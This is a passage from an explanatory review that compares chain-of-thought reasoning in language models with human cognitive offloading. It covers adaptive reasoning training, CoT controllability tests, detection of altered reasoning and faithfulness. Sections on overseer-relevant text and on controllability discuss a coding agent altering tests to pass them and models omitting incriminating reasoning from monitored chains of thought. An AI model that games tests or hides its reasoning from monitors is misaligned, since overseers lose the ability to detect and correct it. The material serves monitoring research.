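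The comparison has weaknesses. The companies hide their models' original chains of thought, so Luo and colleagues used other text as a stand-in, and they cannot confirm that it reflects what happens inside the models. Astra's hidden reasoning also stayed on at its lowest setting while the other models' was switched off, so Astra may have written some of its steps where the researchers couldn't see them.

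Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra uses fewer output tokens than almost every other model of similar ability. OpenAI's system card says that Astra seems to have "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". This leaves open how much of the change is habit and how much is ability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions the model's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps as one reason its reasoning is harder to monitor.

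The same model can also write very different amounts depending on its settings. Claude Fable 5.1 lets users choose from five effort levels. On Artificial Analysis's collection of tests, it produced 13.1 million tokens at the lowest level and 143.7 million at the highest, and its score rose from 58 to 66. One level below the maximum, it scored 65 and cost about a quarter less per task.

### The same triggers in people

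Difficulty prompts both people and models to write, but the effect in people is far stronger. In the experiment with 158 students, going from two letters to ten lowered accuracy without paper by 96 points and raised the odds of writing about a hundredfold. A model's odds of a long answer rose by a factor of 1.11 for each 10-point drop in accuracy, so the same increase in difficulty would raise them only 2.7 times. This comparison is rough, because the prompt told the models not to write, while the students were free to choose. But without that instruction, the models wrote at length on nearly every GSM8K question, easy or hard, so difficulty could have affected only how much they wrote.

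Models depend on instructions much more than people do. People who had no instructions about reminders still set them, though less often than people who did. Rewording one sentence of a prompt can change how often a model writes its reasoning out by tens of percentage points, without changing how much the model needs to.

Like the students' practice lists, the five bare answers influenced how the next task was done. Students who had practised on long lists wrote down short ones unnecessarily, which did little harm. Models shown bare examples instead tended to write too little, and their accuracy fell.

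People look things up less when each look takes a fraction of a second longer. The experiments on models have no direct counterpart to this delay. An effort setting can make a model write less, but it works like an instruction and doesn't make each token harder for the model to produce.

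## Whether models can judge and control their own writing

For a model, metacognition would mean judging whether a problem needs written reasoning, adjusting how much it writes accordingly, and perhaps controlling what the text contains. A model could judge well which problems need writing and still be unable to change how it writes, so researchers test these abilities separately.

### Whether confidence predicts the need to write

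Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, had models answer questions directly and measured how confident they were. When confidence fell below a threshold, the model answered again with its reasoning mode on. The researchers compared four measures:

- **Stated confidence:** the model gives a probability that its answer is right.
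- **P(True):** the researchers ask the model whether its answer is true or false and read off the probability it assigns to "true".
- **Margin:** the gap between the probabilities of the model's two likeliest predictions.
- **Perplexity:** how improbable the model found the tokens of its own answer.

For each measure, they used a tenth of the questions to find the threshold that used the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning, then applied that threshold to the rest. The last column of the table shows a perfect gate, which turns reasoning on exactly when the direct answer is wrong.

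| Model | Accuracy, always direct | Accuracy, always reasoning | Reasoning used, stated confidence | Reasoning used, best measure | Reasoning used, perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54% | 80% | 99% | 68% (margin) | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 84% | 99% | 74% (P(True)) | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 79% | 100% | 91% (P(True)) | 42% |

The two larger models could skip reasoning on a quarter to a third of questions with almost no loss of accuracy. For the smallest model, no measure consistently did better than choosing questions at random. Using stated confidence to decide when to skip reasoning saved almost no reasoning in any of the models. In people, stated confidence predicts who will set reminders even after researchers control for accuracy. In these models, token probabilities were more informative than stated confidence, though the best probability measure differed from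 model to model.

To decide whether to write out its reasoning, a model needs to judge how much writing would improve its answer, not just whether its direct answer would be right. With GPT-OSS-20B, the perfect gate, which turns reasoning on only when the direct answer would be wrong, would do so for 46% of questions. The model would still get 15% of all questions wrong, so about a third of the reasoning would fail to correct the answer. But the gate would be 5 points more accurate than always reasoning, because reasoning sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

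Training can apparently make confidence more useful. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, so their confidence should match how often they are right. Having the models reason only when their confidence was low captured most of the attainable gain in accuracy. At the default threshold, they reasoned on 28–33% of questions.

Reasoning also makes a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as their chains of thought went on. This could help a model decide when to stop writing, but not whether to start, because the improvement comes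 only after it has begun.

Other researchers have used small classifiers called probes to look for a judgement in the activations. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Afzal and colleagues (2025) found that probes may reveal whether a chain-of-thought will succeed. Such a probe does not by itself predict the benefit of writing, because a direct answer would also succeed on an easy question. Finding the information in the activations also does not show that the model uses it to decide anything. The threshold experiments do not show this either, because the researchers' rule made the choice.

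In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to decide for themselves how much to reason. Four of the six models tested were more accurate on average when they chose than when they always reasoned. Qwen3.5-9B gained 6.7 points and wrote 24% fewer tokens. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, also improved, but it did better still with its reasoning mode off. The other two, GPT-OSS-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, lost 3.5 and 5.2 points, though both wrote much less.

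Even with its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 12,800 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, so the choice was between more and less written work.

### Too long on easy problems, too short on hard ones

Without outside control, reasoning models often misjudge how much to write. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning was given a school-level problem about how far apart two cars will be two hours after one passes the other, if they drive on at 70 and 60 miles per hour. The model wrote more than 2,600 tokens before settling on 20 miles. It worked out early that the speeds differ by 10 miles per hour, but it kept rechecking whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

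The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, with little gain in accuracy. They also tend to reason too little about complex problems. However, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds that on relatively easy questions, models often detect small increases in difficulty and lengthen their reasoning accordingly, though they still write more than they need.

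When a model stops too early on a hard problem, it has often dropped a line of reasoning before it led anywhere, even though the whole text may be very long. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) found that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. Harder problems probably produce both more switching and more errors, so these figures don't show how many of the wrong answers would have been right if the model had followed each line of thought for longer.

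The long answers to easy problems resemble people's habit of setting more reminders than they need. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that, with the best measure for each model, 26–51% of questions got reasoning although the direct answer was already right, while only about 1% did not get reasoning that would have corrected a wrong answer. The researchers chose their thresholds to protect accuracy, which makes needless reasoning far more likely than missed corrections, so this imbalance is not evidence of a bias in the models.

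Models' choices about how much reasoning to write only partly resemble people's choices about reminders. Studies of reasoning length usually have no break-even point like the one for reminders, so "too long" means only that a shorter answer would have done as well. The causes may differ too. People seem to overuse reminders partly because they distrust their memory and partly because they dislike effort. A model whose training never penalized length wasn't pushed to stop early, however confident it was. Habit is a closer parallel, and some of the best evidence for it comes from attempts to train it away.

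### Training models to choose

A developer can teach a model when to reason by comparing the model's results with and without reasoning on the same problem. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) does this with mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The trained model makes its choice in the first token or tokens of its reasoning section, and lowering a confidence threshold makes it give short answers more often. At a threshold of 0.75, it gave short answers to 62 of 500 problems and got 83.8% of all 500 right. At 0.70, it gave short answers to 155 and got 82.2% of all 500 right.

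Other methods use different signals. *CAT* (2026) uses the model's own confidence to estimate difficulty. *Thinkless* (2025) trains the choice of mode separately from the accuracy of the answer. GPT-5 used a separate router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

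Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, worked with two small models that had learned from R1. These models write their reasoning between two markers and then write a solution for the user. To skip the reasoning, the model produces the closing marker straight away. The solution can still contain some working, so this too is a choice between long and short text. Training gave each attempt at a problem the following score:

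score = correct + δ × skipped − reference accuracy

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "skipped" is 1 if the model left out the reasoning. The bonus for skipping, δ, was 0.05 in the main experiment. The reference accuracy is the fraction of 16 attempts in which the original model solved that problem.

If skipping and reasoning both match or beat the original model, then averaged over many attempts, training favours skipping when it lowers accuracy by less than δ, the bonus for skipping. Suppose δ is 5 percentage points and a model solves a problem 96% of the time with reasoning and 93% without. Skipping lowers accuracy by only 3 points, so training pushes the model to skip. If the model succeeds only 80% of the time without reasoning, training pushes it to reason.

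There was an obstacle at the start. The original models always reasoned, so they produced no skipped attempts for training to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore made half the attempts begin with the closing marker and the other half with a typical opening word such as "Alright". After training, the models made the choice without this help. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets:

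| Test | Original, always reasoning | Original, always skipping | After training | Reasoning skipped after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% (682) | 85.1% (283) | 91.0% (309) | 99.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% (3,674) | 80.6% (697) | 92.0% (1,875) | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 53.5% (10,306) | 24.2% (1,929) | 55.6% (8,599) | 6.3% |

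The model learned to skip reasoning where it had added little and keep it where it had added a lot. Better choices about when to reason probably don't explain all of the gain in accuracy, because reinforcement learning can also make a model better at solving the problems. Another method, which penalized length but never skipped reasoning, raised this model's average accuracy by 1.0 point, while AdaptThink raised it by 2.3 points.

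Zhang and colleagues also varied the bonus, using the smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Bonus δ | Skipped on GSM8K | Skipped on MATH-500 | Skipped on AIME 2024 | Average change in accuracy | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 0.2% | +5.5 points | −33% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 77% | 40% | +2.4 points | −53% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 90% | 84% | −0.5 points | −65% |

The top row gives the best evidence about habit. Even with no bonus for skipping, the model learned to skip reasoning on most school problems, and its accuracy rose. It had previously reasoned about every one, apparently because it had never tried anything else. Similarly, the students who had practised on long lists kept writing down short ones.

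With the largest bonus for skipping reasoning, the model skipped it on most AIME problems, even though reasoning had raised the original model's accuracy on AIME from 14% to 29%. The small model probably couldn't solve many of those problems with or without reasoning, and when reasoning makes no difference to the result, any bonus favours skipping it.

AdaptThink gives the model the same bonus for skipping reasoning whether its answer is right or wrong, and a model that reasons loses the same amount whether it uses 300 tokens or 10,000. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a bonus only for correct answers. A correct answer without reasoning gets the full bonus. One with reasoning gets a share that shrinks as the text gets longer, and shrinks faster on easy problems. For example, a correct answer with reasoning of the usual length gets 41% of the bonus on a problem the original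 model always solved, and 74% on one it solved a third of the time.

When2Think started from the same kind of 1.5-billion-parameter model as Zhang and colleagues. It raised the share of 2024 AIME problems solved within three tries from 46% to 56% and cut the text by 28%. In the same tests, AdaptThink cut the text by 59% but solved 45% of the problems. On an easier set of school problems, though, the When2Think model was 6 points more accurate than the original and wrote 78% more, so making a model choose better does not always make it write less.

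### A price for every token

A simpler reward makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus a price c for every token of written reasoning. Let d be its chance of being right if it answers directly, w its chance if it writes first, and n the number of tokens it would write. On average it earns d by answering directly and w − c × n by writing. Writing is therefore worthwhile when

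w − d > c × n

In words, the model should write when the gain in its chance of being right exceeds the price times the length. With an invented price of 0.0001, a hundred tokens have to raise the chance by one percentage point to pay for themselves. Three invented problems give different answers:

| Problem | Chance if direct | Chance after writing | Tokens | Gain | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
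| Easy | 92% | 98% | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Answer directly |
| Moderately hard | 30% | 85% | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Write |
| Very hard | 5% | 15% | 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Answer directly |

Writing out its reasoning would triple the model's chance of solving the very hard problem, but under this reward the length penalty outweighs that gain. Some apparent cases of giving up too early could therefore be correct responses to the penalty. A user who badly needs the hard problem solved would want a smaller penalty.

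The invented participant who remembered 54% of the special circles unaided and 90% with reminders should have been indifferent to using reminders when each circle remembered with them was worth 6 points instead of 10. Better accuracy would gain them 10 × (0.90 − 0.54) = 3.6 points per circle, and the lower reward would lose them 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 points. A model breaks even in the same way when w − d equals c × n.

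A participant gives up points only when a reminder works, while a model loses reward for every token even if its answer is wrong. The participant also sees the offer before choosing, but a model in training may never see the penalty per token and has to learn from which attempts earned more reward. It can learn to follow the rule on familiar kinds of problem without ever estimating its own chances of success, and it may go badly wrong on unfamiliar ones.

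### Text that only an overseer needs

The rule counts only text that makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose a coding agent could pass a test by altering the test instead of fixing the program, and that it could carry this out with or without writing the plan down. If the note takes 150 tokens, it lowers the reward by 0.015 and changes nothing else. Training will tend to reinforce attempts that leave it out, even though it is the one passage that an overseer most needs. No one has to intend concealment for this to happen. With a price of zero, the reward would be indifferent to the note, and it would survive only through habit or chance. (Developers could also reward informative text directly, which raises problems of its own.)

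One reply is that the written steps that help a model reach an answer are often the same ones that inform a reader, as in a long multiplication. A modest penalty on length might then remove mostly repetition, such as the third reconsideration of the two cars, and leave a text that is easier to read. As evidence for this overlap, OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and that GPT-6 Astra does not seem able to hide its reasoning when a task requires writing it out.

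But the overlap lasts only as long as the model needs the text. Suppose a later model can solve the moderately hard problem directly 80% of the time, while its chance after writing is still 85%. The gain from writing falls from 0.55 to 0.05, but the penalty is still 0.20, so the best choice is now to write nothing, and an overseer loses all 2,000 tokens. The reply therefore works well for tasks at the limit of a model's ability, but poorly for harmful actions that a model can work out without writing.

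### Following instructions about the reasoning

A model that detects that its reasoning is being monitored might omit the incriminating parts or make them look harmless. Testing this directly is difficult because researchers would need a model that tries to deceive them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced an indirect test, CoT-Control, which measures whether models can follow instructions about their own chains of thought.

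Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a question from an existing benchmark with one such instruction. The questions cover science, general knowledge, programming and the use of software tools. A model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, add a given word to the end of every sentence, or answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The score, called CoT controllability, is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

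When instructions applied to their reasoning, the current frontier models among the 13 tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports 36.1% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models scored much higher, at 37.8–69.3%, when the instructions applied to their final answers, so they could follow such instructions in principle. They also often noticed their failures. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used the word four more times.

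Three things affected the scores:

- **Length:** models had less control over longer chains of thought. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in only 0.3% of those that were 10,000 characters long. Part of this may be simple arithmetic. A model that breaks a rule in one sentence out of a hundred, at random, will get through ten sentences without a slip 90% of the time but through two hundred only 13% of the time.
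- **Size:** larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, though the effect tapered off.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics.

Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI also used a program to search for prompts that would improve control, but the gains mostly did not carry over to new kinds of instruction.

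OpenAI found the low scores reassuring because a model that cannot keep one word out of its reasoning probably cannot keep out a whole plan. OpenAI acknowledges some of the gaps in this inference. Following an odd request from a user is different from pursuing a goal of one's own, and the tests cover only a few kinds of control. A model that doesn't need to write a plan down can also leave it out without being able to censor itself. Direct training pressure on the reasoning text could also make it less informative, whatever the model's controllability score. The Decoder's examples of such pressure include training models to shorten their reasoning, which a per-token penalty does.

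*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) traces part of this low control, which was still unexplained in March, to how the reasoning begins. Two of the open models studied start with "Okay" more than 98% of the time, even when instructions rule it out, and then carry on in their usual style. Getting the models past this opening raised compliance substantially. Low scores therefore partly reflect a habit of starting in a certain way, which is weaker protection than an inability to control the reasoning would be.

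They also found that adding or restyling text and leaving text out behave like separate abilities. Across twelve models, those better at adding markers or changing the style tended to be somewhat worse at avoiding words. Changing the opening mainly helped with adding and restyling. Leaving things out is the greater worry for an overseer, and models that were better at it were often harder to monitor, while those better at adding and restyling were mostly easier to monitor. A single average over all the instructions can therefore hide how well a model leaves things out.

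OpenAI had proposed the test as an early warning. Within six months, the share of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens that complied with the instruction rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

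## What offloading costs people and models

People who write something down have less reason to remember it. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff ran three experiments, each with 172 students, to measure the effect on memory.

### Faster copying, weaker memory

In the first experiment, students used a tablet to copy 20 patterns, each made of 12 pictures of everyday objects. They could not see the pattern and their copy at the same time. Half the students had to wait two seconds whenever they opened the pattern. Later, everyone took a surprise test in which they rebuilt the patterns from memory, choosing from the 12 original pictures and 12 new ones.

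Students who didn't have to wait opened each pattern 3.6 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for those who did. They finished a copy in 49 seconds instead of 55, not counting the waits, and made no more errors than the others. But in the surprise test they put only 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

The students who waited might have used the two seconds to rehearse, so the third experiment controlled offloading directly. Half of the students could copy only one picture each time they opened the pattern, which forced them to look at least 12 times. Half of each group knew that a memory test was coming.

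| How students copied | Expected a test | Pictures placed correctly from memory | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they chose | No | 4.7 | 43 seconds |
| As they chose | Yes | 5.2 | 45 seconds |
| One picture per look | No | 1.8 | 35 seconds |
| One picture per look | Yes | 4.2 | 45 seconds |

Students who were forced to offload remembered 2.9 fewer pictures when they didn't expect a test. When they did, the difference shrank to 1.0 and was no longer statistically significant. However, the students who expected a test took ten seconds longer per copy, presumably because they were memorizing, so they lost the time that offloading had saved.

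Warning students about the memory test did not reduce the memory loss in the second experiment, where all students chose how often to look at patterns of eight pictures. Students who could look without waiting remembered 1.0 fewer pictures than those who had to wait when neither group was warned, and 1.1 fewer when both were. The warning raised scores by about one picture in both groups.

### Trusting the notes

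Offloading can also help memory. Storm and Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, found that people remembered a second file better if they had saved the first before studying the second. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, Storm explains that people stop holding on to what they have saved and concentrate on the new material. The benefit disappeared when people had reason to think saving was unreliable, or when the first file contained too little to interfere with the second.

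*Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (Runge, Frings and Tempel, 2020) replicated the effect and extended it to memory for movements. *The saving enhanced memory effect* (Fellers and Storm, 2024) found it even when people saved only some of the items.

Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they think the saving is reliable. This becomes a problem when people lose notes they expected to keep. In *Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020) had people write down lists of words that were all related to one missing word. People who had expected to have their lists during recall were more likely to falsely recall the missing word. They may have remembered the theme of the list better than the words on it.

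### What a model keeps

When a model writes 558 in the middle of a multiplication, its weights don't change, and later passes can still use the number and the activations stored with it. People may remember less of what they write down, but this has no direct counterpart in a model within a conversation. If a developer's software deletes the text, the model loses the stored activations too, whereas a person who loses a shopping list usually still remembers some of it.

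Any lasting effect on a model would have to come through training. If a developer always lets a model write out its reasoning during reinforcement learning, the reward never depends on how well the model answers directly, so that ability could weaken or fail to improve. This would be more like a person getting out of practice than forgetting a list. Researchers could test for it by measuring how well the model answers without a chain of thought before and after such training.

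The benefit people get from saving a file doesn't apply directly to models either. A person can put a saved file out of mind, but a model's written reasoning stays in its input, where it might still distract the network.

### The price of a token

Offloading saved the students time but slows a model down. Students who relied more on memory had to study each pattern for longer, averaging 20 seconds at the first look instead of 14. A network takes one pass per token no matter how much useful work it does internally, so answering directly is almost always faster than writing out a solution.

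As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 30 billion parameters therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning take about 300 trillion. Each new token also takes slightly more computation as the text grows, because attention covers more positions.

A network can process the tokens of a long question together, but it has to write its own tokens one at a time. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, writing 5,000 reasoning tokens before the answer would delay it by 50 seconds.

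### A word added to a list

Anyone with access to a person's notes can change them. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people would notice. Students heard four lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a file. After each list, the screen went blank for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. The file then reappeared, and the students wrote down the words they had heard and how confident they were about each. During the last pause, a researcher secretly added a word to the file.

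All 72 students in the first experiment copied the added word, but 19 of them gave it a confidence of 0%, so not all of them believed they had heard it. Average confidence was 79% when the word was in the middle of the list and 46% when it was at the top, compared with 89% for the real words. When the researchers said they might have added a word and asked which one, 28% of students identified it when it was in the middle and 53% when it was at the top, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

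In the third experiment, 120 students saw the words one at a time and said whether they had heard each one. With their file available, 78% accepted the added word. Without a file, they accepted only 4% of completely new words. So most students trusted the file, even though they would probably have rejected the word if they had relied on memory alone.

In a later test without the file, just under half of the students still said that the added word had been on the last list, compared with 70% for words that really had been. In the second experiment, with 40 students, the figures were 60% and 66%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

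### Altered chains of thought

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four large open models. They altered half of the chains of thought, put them back as though the models had written them, and asked the models whether anyone had changed the text.

Without a warning that the reasoning might have been altered, the models did no better than chance at detecting changes. With a warning, most results were only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and many were not significantly different from it, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. The models did best when the researchers had inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest. When the inserted sentence was related to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell below chance.

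The researchers also told the models what kind of change they had made and asked where it was. On one set of questions, the models found the rainforest sentence 42.5–89.5% of the time, but a deleted or reworded step less than 10% of the time. In one of the rare successes, Kimi K2.5 noticed that the text discussed option G and then option I, but never H.

Both people and models tended to miss changes that fitted in. The word that Risko and colleagues added fitted in because all the words on the list were unrelated. The students had heard the real words only minutes earlier, so they could have checked the file against their memory. The models' activations were computed from the altered text, so they had no memory of the original and could detect the change only if something in the text itself was odd.

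This would explain why the models were no better at spotting changes in their own reasoning than in another model's. Recognizing their own style could in principle have helped, but apparently it didn't. More capable models may do better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 detected about a third of inserted reasoning that argued against its usual preferences, without ever flagging genuine text.

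### Repairing a mistake or building on it

A model can recover from altered reasoning without mentioning the tampering in its output. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved. They cut each chain-of-thought at one of five points, changed it there and had the same model continue eight times. Most changes affected a single step, for example by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia.

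The models nearly always reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Changes near the beginning did more damage, and the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) recovered least often. In one problem, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem statement.

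Recovering took extra text. After a wrong step was inserted, eight of the nine models wrote 9–32% more than they had originally, and after an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph they wrote 53–665% more. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote several times as much after every kind of change, even when the inserted step was correct, so most of its extra text was probably not for recovery.

Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover after their reasoning is changed. They appeared in about 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning and more often just after most kinds of change. When another model's rewording made the reasoning more assertive without changing its content, the original model continued in that style, expressed doubt in only about 8% of sentences and got more answers wrong. Adding the word "Wait" after a change raised the success rate on logic problems by 20.5 points when the change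 was unrelated reasoning early in the text, but by about three points or less for other kinds of change.

Models have much more trouble recovering from larger disruptions. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started models off with reasoning about a different question or with a complete solution that ended in a wrong answer. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%. The larger models could identify irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly when asked, but often continued it when it was presented as their own. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a complete wrong solution helped, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

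The two experiments are compatible because von Recum and colleagues left most of the model's own correct reasoning in place, which it could return to, while Yang and colleagues gave it only the misleading text. The result from Yang and colleagues is closer to what happens when a model misreads a question at the start, although a model's own misreading may be easier or harder to correct than one that researchers choose.

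A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes correcting an altered step from silently bypassing it. (Researchers also use such edits to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all.)

A model that notices an error may still fail to correct it. Reasoning models have become much better at finding mistakes. In a test of finding the first wrong step in a long piece of arithmetic, von Recum and colleagues report scores of 44% for GPT-4 and 91% for OpenAI's o3. But *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four small models without special training in reasoning solved fewer than 40% of problems even when shown where their error was.

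### Tasks on which written reasoning hurts

Written reasoning can make an answer worse even when it contains no errors. People do worse at some tasks when they put their thinking into words; describing a face, for example, can make it harder to recognize later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six such tasks from psychology and tested whether chain-of-thought also hurt the performance of the models of the time.

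Written reasoning made models do worse on three of the tasks: recognizing faces, learning categories that have exceptions, and judging whether a string of letters follows the same hidden rules as a set of examples. People often judge such strings better by intuition than by trying to state the rules. On the string task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned in writing, scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so written reasoning may not account for the whole gap, but GPT-4o also did worse when it used a chain-of-thought.

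On the other three tasks, written reasoning left the models' accuracy about the same or improved it. One of these tasks asks people to choose between options with many features, which strains their memory. A model has the whole list in its input, so it doesn't face the same limit. Tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate are worth testing on models, but whether written reasoning also hurts models depends on why deliberation hurts people.

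Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. They varied how much models could reason about the same questions, so the longer texts were not due to harder questions. One question was how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with an irrelevant probability about their varieties added. With more reasoning, Claude models became more likely to use the probability in their answer instead of answering two. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Longer reasoning led some of them to rely less on study time, the best predictor, and more on plausible but less useful facts such as hours of sleep. Including examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

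Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out such failures, so the results don't show how common these failures are. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on the broad collection of tests that Artificial Analysis used rose with the effort level, so the tasks where more reasoning helped outweighed any where it hurt.

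## Whether the written text carries the reasoning

If a model still answers correctly after researchers alter its chain-of-thought, it may not have used the altered part. An overseer reading the text may then learn little about how the model reached its answer.

### What the model needs and what a reader needs

A model's answer can depend on text that is almost meaningless to a reader. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write its steps in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. The model needed those steps to solve the problems, but nobody without the codebook could follow them.

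Readable text can also come too late to affect the answer. In an example from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". Before R1 had written any reasoning, a program that read its activations could predict its answer with over 90% confidence. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

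Text can inform a reader without being complete. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is not fully faithful because it omits a step that led to the answer, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. OpenAI therefore cares mainly about monitorability, which is how well a monitor can identify properties of a model's behaviour from what it sees.

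### Cutting, spoiling and rewording the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning in four ways. The paper illustrates the edits with 5!, or 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. The model writes out the multiplication, then the result, 120, and then its answer.

| Edit | What replaces the model's own text | What it suggests if the model still answers 120 |
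|---|---|---|
| Truncating | Only the line 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 | The model didn't need the later lines |
| Inserting a mistake | The same steps, but with 100 as the product | The model isn't relying on that line |
| Paraphrasing | The same steps, with "times" instead of the symbol | The exact wording doesn't matter |
| Replacing | Rows of dots | The model didn't need the content |

Models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. They relied on it most in AQuA and LogiQA, two sets of logical reasoning questions, possibly because they did poorly on these without written steps. Across all the tasks, however, how much models relied on the text did not closely match how much it improved their accuracy. Neither the exact wording nor the extra computation seemed to explain the improvement by itself, although some later models do gain from filler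 text.

Lanham and colleagues found less faithful reasoning in larger models on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) disputes part of this trend. A weak model that tends to pick option A whatever it has written will rarely change its answer when its text is edited, so it appears to ignore the text. Once the results were corrected for such preferences, the less capable models no longer looked very unfaithful. A large model may already have the information in its text, so it can give the same answer after the text is edited even if the original text described its reasoning accurately.

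### Finding the answer before the text reaches it

Editing the reasoning text shows whether an answer depends on it, but not when the model reached that answer. Researchers study the timing by training probes to predict the answer from the network's activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) build a simple probe for yes/no questions. They record the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts and average them separately for questions that the model ends up answering "yes" and "no". Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in activation space. If the activations for new questions point along this direction when the model later answers "yes" but not when it answers "no", they contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

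Boppana and colleagues tried to follow an answer through an entire chain-of-thought. Simple probes failed, so they trained probes that combine activations from many positions. At each point, they also cut the text off and made the model answer, and used a second language model to check whether the first had committed to an answer in the text so far. They used MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

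On the recall questions, the probe predicted the final answer well from the start, while the second model did as well only later. The table shows the difference between their rates of improvement over the course of the text. A value near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

| Model | Recall questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

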